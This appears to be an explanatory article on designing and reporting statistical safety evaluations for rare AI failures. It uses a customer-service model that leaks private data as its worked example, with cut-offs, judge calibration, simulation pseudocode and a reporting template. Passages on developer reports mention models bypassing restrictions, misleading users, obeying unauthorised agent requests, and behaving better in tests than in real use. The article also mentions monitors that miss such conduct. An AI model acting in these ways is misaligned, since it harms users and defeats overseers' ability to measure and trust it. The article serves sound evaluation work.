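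## How should an evaluation for a rare failure be planned and reported?

An evaluation plan starts from a decision, such as whether to release a model, and works back to the number of runs. The plan below uses the model and judge from the running example. Its costs and rates are invented, but the error probabilities are calculated from them.

### The claim, the limit and the trial

A developer is preparing a customer-service assistant that sometimes reveals one customer's private data to another. The developer expects 100,000 conversations a day, and a separate filter blocks 99% of leaks. It can tolerate two unblocked leaks a day, so it sets the limit before filtering at 0.2%, or 1 in 500 conversations. The developer does not know that the model's true failure rate is 0.1%.

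In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests that anyone reading an evaluation ask what it measured and what claims that supports. A developer can answer both questions before the first run. Here, the claim will be that the model leaks private data in fewer than 1 in 500 conversations that begin like last month's. This claim does not cover attackers who try to extract data, so the developer needs a separate red-teaming test for that.

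The developer draws opening messages at random from last month's traffic so that the sample matches the claim. A public set of harmful requests would be a poor substitute. Kaur compared two such sets with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The sets may still resemble real attacks, but a comparison with ordinary use can't establish whether they do.

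Each trial is a whole conversation in which a second AI model plays the user. A trial counts as a failure if any reply leaks data. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic grades simulated conversations this way, because a model may refuse at first and then comply after several follow-up questions. Each conversation starts from a different customer's message, which keeps the trials close to independent.

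### Setting the error risks from costs

The judge labels every conversation, and people check every one it flags. The developer must decide how many confirmed failures to accept. A higher cut-off makes it more likely that an unacceptable model is certified, but less likely that an acceptable one is delayed.

Suppose the developer thinks that releasing a model at the 0.2% limit would do 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. From experience with earlier models, it gives a 20% chance that the rate is at the limit and an 80% chance that it is 0.1%. With 25,000 conversations, the options include:

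| Confirmed failures allowed | Chance of approving a model at 0.2% | Chance of delaying a model at 0.1% | Expected cost if a miss is 50 times as bad as a delay | If 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.2% | 40% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 26 | 0.8% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 29 | 3.1% | 7% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.8% | 2% | 0.90 | 0.19 |

Losses are measured in unnecessary delays, with a miss counted as 50 delays. For a cut-off of 26, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8% × 50 for misses plus 0.8 × 20% × 1 for delays, or 0.24. No other cut-off has a lower expected loss at this ratio. A conventional 5% significance level would allow 30 failures and give about twice the expected loss. The table is based on the cautious assumption that the judge catches 82% of an unsafe model's failures and 90% of an acceptable model's.

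Kaur gets the same cut-off with a different calculation. The evidence must multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by no more than 1/(cost ratio × prior odds), here 1/(50 × 0.25), or 0.08. Finding 26 confirmed failures multiplies the odds by 0.055, which is within the limit, but finding 27 multiplies them by 0.10, which exceeds it.

If a miss were 500 times as bad as a delay, the best cut-off would be 22, and the test would delay about half of all acceptable models. A developer who finds that many delays unacceptable needs to add runs rather than loosen the cut-off.

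### Labels and the decision rule

The developer also uses the same conversations to test four other behaviours, and it will publish a list of those that pass. Each entry on the list is a separate claim, so a Bonferroni correction limits the risk of false certification to 1% for each behaviour. The cut-off of 26 also meets this limit.

The judge will flag about 270 conversations for each behaviour. Reviewers also need about 100 planted failures per behaviour to measure how many real failures the judge catches. The planted failures should come from the model under test and include every kind of leak the developer can provoke, because, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns, some kinds of harm are harder for a judge to recognise than others.

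The cut-off depends on the result of that calibration. If the judge flags 90 of the 100 planted failures, the lower end of the 95% interval for its true positive rate is 82%, and the developer allows 26 confirmed failures. The cut-off is 24 if the judge flags 85 and 29 if it flags 95.

Planted failures cannot reveal a kind of leak that nobody thought of. Reviewers therefore also read 2,000 random conversations that the judge did not flag. Finding two or more failures of the same behaviour blocks approval. If the judge always missed a kind of leak that occurs in 1 of 500 conversations, reviewers would find at least two cases 91% of the time. The check would wrongly block the running model about 2% of the time.

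In all, reviewers read about 3,900 conversations. At five minutes each, that takes about 320 hours.

Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, target rates, sampling method and decision criteria in advance. The developer should also fix the judge's version and instructions, and send any conversation that the judge fails to label to the reviewers. It writes down what each result will lead to:

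- If there are no more failures than the cut-off allows and the check of unflagged conversations is clean, it releases the model with the stated claim.
- If there are more, it delays the release, fixes the model and retests it on fresh conversations. It reports every attempt, since repeated tests give an unchanged model more chances to pass.
- If the unflagged conversations contain two or more failures, it repairs the judge before drawing any conclusion about the model.
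- If a single leak is far more serious than the definition anticipated, the developer investigates it whatever the total.

### A simulation of the whole plan

The table of costs leaves out several complications, such as correlated conversations and chance variation in the calibration. Formulas that cover all of them at once are hard to derive, but a short program can imitate the evaluation thousands of times. For the plan above, the steps are:

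```
choose a true failure rate for each of the 5 behaviours
repeat 10,000 times:
    for each behaviour:
        for each customer:
            draw a personal failure probability from a beta distribution
                (mean = true failure rate, spread set by the correlation)
            for each of the customer's conversations:
                draw failure or harmless with that probability
        flag each failure with probability TPR
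        flag each harmless conversation with probability FPR
        remove the false flags, as reviewers would
        k = number of confirmed failures

        draw 100 planted failures; flag each with probability TPR
        low = lower end of the 95% interval for TPR from that sample
        risk = 5% / 5        (Bonferroni correction)
        cutoff = largest count c such that a model at the 0.2% limit,
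                 with TPR = low, has at most c confirmed failures
                 with probability no greater than risk
        approve the behaviour if k is no greater than cutoff
    record the approvals
report how often each behaviour was approved
report how often at least one behaviour at the limit was approved
```

Evaluators run the program at least twice, once with the true rate set to 0.2% to estimate the false certification rate and once with it set to 0.1% to estimate the power. Each estimate is the share of repetitions that end in approval. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points for an estimate near 1% and 0.4 points for one near 80%. To plan a comparison of two models, evaluators can simulate both and replace the approval rule with Fisher's exact test.

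The next table gives approximate results for one behaviour. They come from calculations with the same assumptions, not from a run of the program.

| Design | False certification | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 customers, one conversation each | 0.2% | 80% |
| 10,000 customers, one conversation each | 0.3% | 30% |
| 2,500 customers, ten conversations each, correlation 0.1 | 1.5% | 75% |
| 25,000 customers, but the judge catches only 60% of real failures and 90% of planted ones | 29% | over 99% |

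It helps to read the false certification column before the power column. Under the last design, nearly every acceptable model passes, but only because the judge misses many failures, and 29% of models at the limit also pass. With 100,000 conversations, that share would rise to about 90%, because the estimated failure rate would be more precise but still too low.

With ten conversations per customer, the false certification rate is above the permitted 1%. To lower it, the developer could use a stricter cut-off or recruit more customers. With only 10,000 conversations, the test still keeps the rate within the limit but fails most acceptable models, so the developer would probably waste its money.

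### Reporting the result

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer completes for each type of harm and each model. It is meant for tests that find no failures, but most of it also suits the plan above. Suppose reviewers confirm 21 leaks, and the judge flags 90 of the 100 planted ones. The main entries would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | One customer's private data revealed to another |
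| Procedure | Simulated conversations from real opening messages, with no deliberate attack |
| Trial unit | One conversation, one per customer |
| Trials and confirmed failures | 25,000 and 21 |
| 95% upper bound on the rate of confirmed failures | 0.12% |
| Planned comparison and power | 0.1% against a limit of 0.2%, 80% power |
| Required likelihood ratio | 0.08, from a cost ratio of 50 and prior odds of 1 to 4 |
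| Achieved likelihood ratio | 0.003 |
| Claim | Fewer than 1 leak in 500 conversations like last month's |

Kaur's template also includes the number of replies per prompt and the correlation between those replies. When runs are correlated, Kaur asks for two upper bounds, an exact one from the actual counts and another from a model of the correlation.

Other fields cover how often the procedure succeeds on models known to be unsafe and on acceptable ones, how much the test prompts differ from real use, and whether rewording a request changes the result. If a failure is too rare to test for, Kaur wants the developer to state that a clean result cannot certify safety and to name the other evidence it relies on.

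The template has no field for the judge's error rates, which can change the conclusion. In this example, dividing the upper bound of 0.12% by the judge's lowest plausible true positive rate raises it to 0.15%. If the judge caught only half of all leaks, the bound would be 0.24%, above the limit. A report should therefore also give the number of planted failures, how the evaluators obtained them, how many the judge caught, and what human reviewers found among the unflagged runs.

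### What developers publish

In a preliminary review of nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents gave the correlation between runs, which readers need to interpret such a rate. Kaur leaves the details to a separate paper, and the documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review provides little evidence about current practice.

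More recent documents include some exact counts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model, about an exercise testing how much the model helps experts with dangerous biology. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

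If each participant counts as an independent trial, the exact 95% intervals are 54% to 96% and 62% to 98%. Some participants worked in teams, and teammates' opinions are probably correlated, so the real uncertainty is larger. These are also opinions about a capability, not observed failures. thezvi mainly complains that the reader cannot tell how much higher the results would have to be for Anthropic to decide that the model had crossed its next risk threshold. More precise counts would not settle that decision without a threshold fixed in advance.

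OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the system cards for GPT-6.2 cover several kinds of failure, including bypassing restrictions, misleading users and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to observe. It also reports a study in which models that reason a lot about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for ranking models than for estimating the failure rate needed to apply a release limit.

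*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* had already argued that companies usually fail to explain why their results on dangerous capabilities indicate safety. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that system cards can still give little detail about how developers obtained their results.

### Guidance from developers and institutes

Anthropic set out its recommendations in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026). Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists its three priorities: defining what to measure before testing, validating AI judges against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. Anthropic also advises developers to document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results, and to measure needless refusals as well as harmful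 replies.

According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that judges may favour longer replies or models from their own developer. A judge may also rate a reply that contains harmful information as safe because it includes a warning. The plan above could easily include a test for this last error, using planted leaks that come with an apology or a privacy notice.

These recommendations address two of the largest sources of error. For a rare failure, though, validating the judge against human reviewers is useful only if it measures the judge's false positive and false negative rates, not just its overall agreement with the reviewers.

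AISI's *LLM judges on trial* presents a statistical framework for assessing a judge's reliability while answering the main research question. This suits an evaluation with few human labels, because the same data can serve both purposes, and the final result can reflect uncertainty about the judge.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives more general advice. It recommends that analysis should account for statistical uncertainty and that simulations of an attack should have enough statistical power to detect meaningful effects. It covers dangerous capabilities, but not tests of alignment or new safeguards.

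It describes a practice in which developers may run part of a benchmark first and expand to the full set only if the results come close to a level of concern. This can save effort when measuring a common ability, but it could mislead developers testing for rare failures. A model with a 0.2% failure rate has a 37% chance of completing 500 runs without a failure, so finding no failures in the first part is a weak reason to stop.

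AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, sets minimum working conditions and includes questions about conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release and had to narrow its assessment. The human review in the plan above would take two full-time reviewers 20 business days, so the developer would need ten reviewers to finish it in four.

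### Cost, secrecy and false precision

For many evaluations, 25,000 runs are impractical, particularly when each agent task takes hours. Enriched sampling may reduce the number, but sometimes the developer can justify only a weaker claim. After 1,000 runs without a confirmed failure, a developer whose judge catches at least 82% of failures can claim a failure rate below 0.36%, but cannot claim to meet the 0.2% limit.

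Kaur argues that completing the template is mostly a matter of reporting data that developers already hold. This is true of counts, trial units and exact bounds, which take almost no effort to publish, but less true of fields that require new experiments, such as running the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe.

The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold prompts and transcripts than statistics. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A count of 21 failures in 25,000 conversations and the judge's error rates would rarely reveal how to cause a failure. But readers who see only these numbers cannot check whether the definition of harm was reasonable or the labels were right.

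Anthropic gives outside evaluators access to confidential information and lets them publish their conclusions. It has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's. Earlier reviews had narrower terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact their review. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. If a developer can block publication, outsiders still can't easily tell whether the published reviews are typical.

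The plan can also look more exact than it is. It assumes that a miss is 50 times as bad as a delay and that one model in five is at the limit, but nobody can measure either figure. The cut-off does not depend on such precision, since any ratio from about 40 to 72 gives the same cut-off of 26. The comparison of the four designs suggests that the assumption about the share of failures the judge catches matters most. Overestimating that share raised the false certification rate to 29%, while putting ten conversations from each customer into the test raised it to only 1.5%. The developer should therefore spend any extra money on finding subtler planted failures.

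Publishing the count also lets readers decide for themselves how much worse a miss is than a delay. With 21 confirmed failures, the model would pass even for a reader who considers a miss 500 times as bad. With 25, it would pass if a miss is 50 times as bad, but not if it is 500 times as bad.
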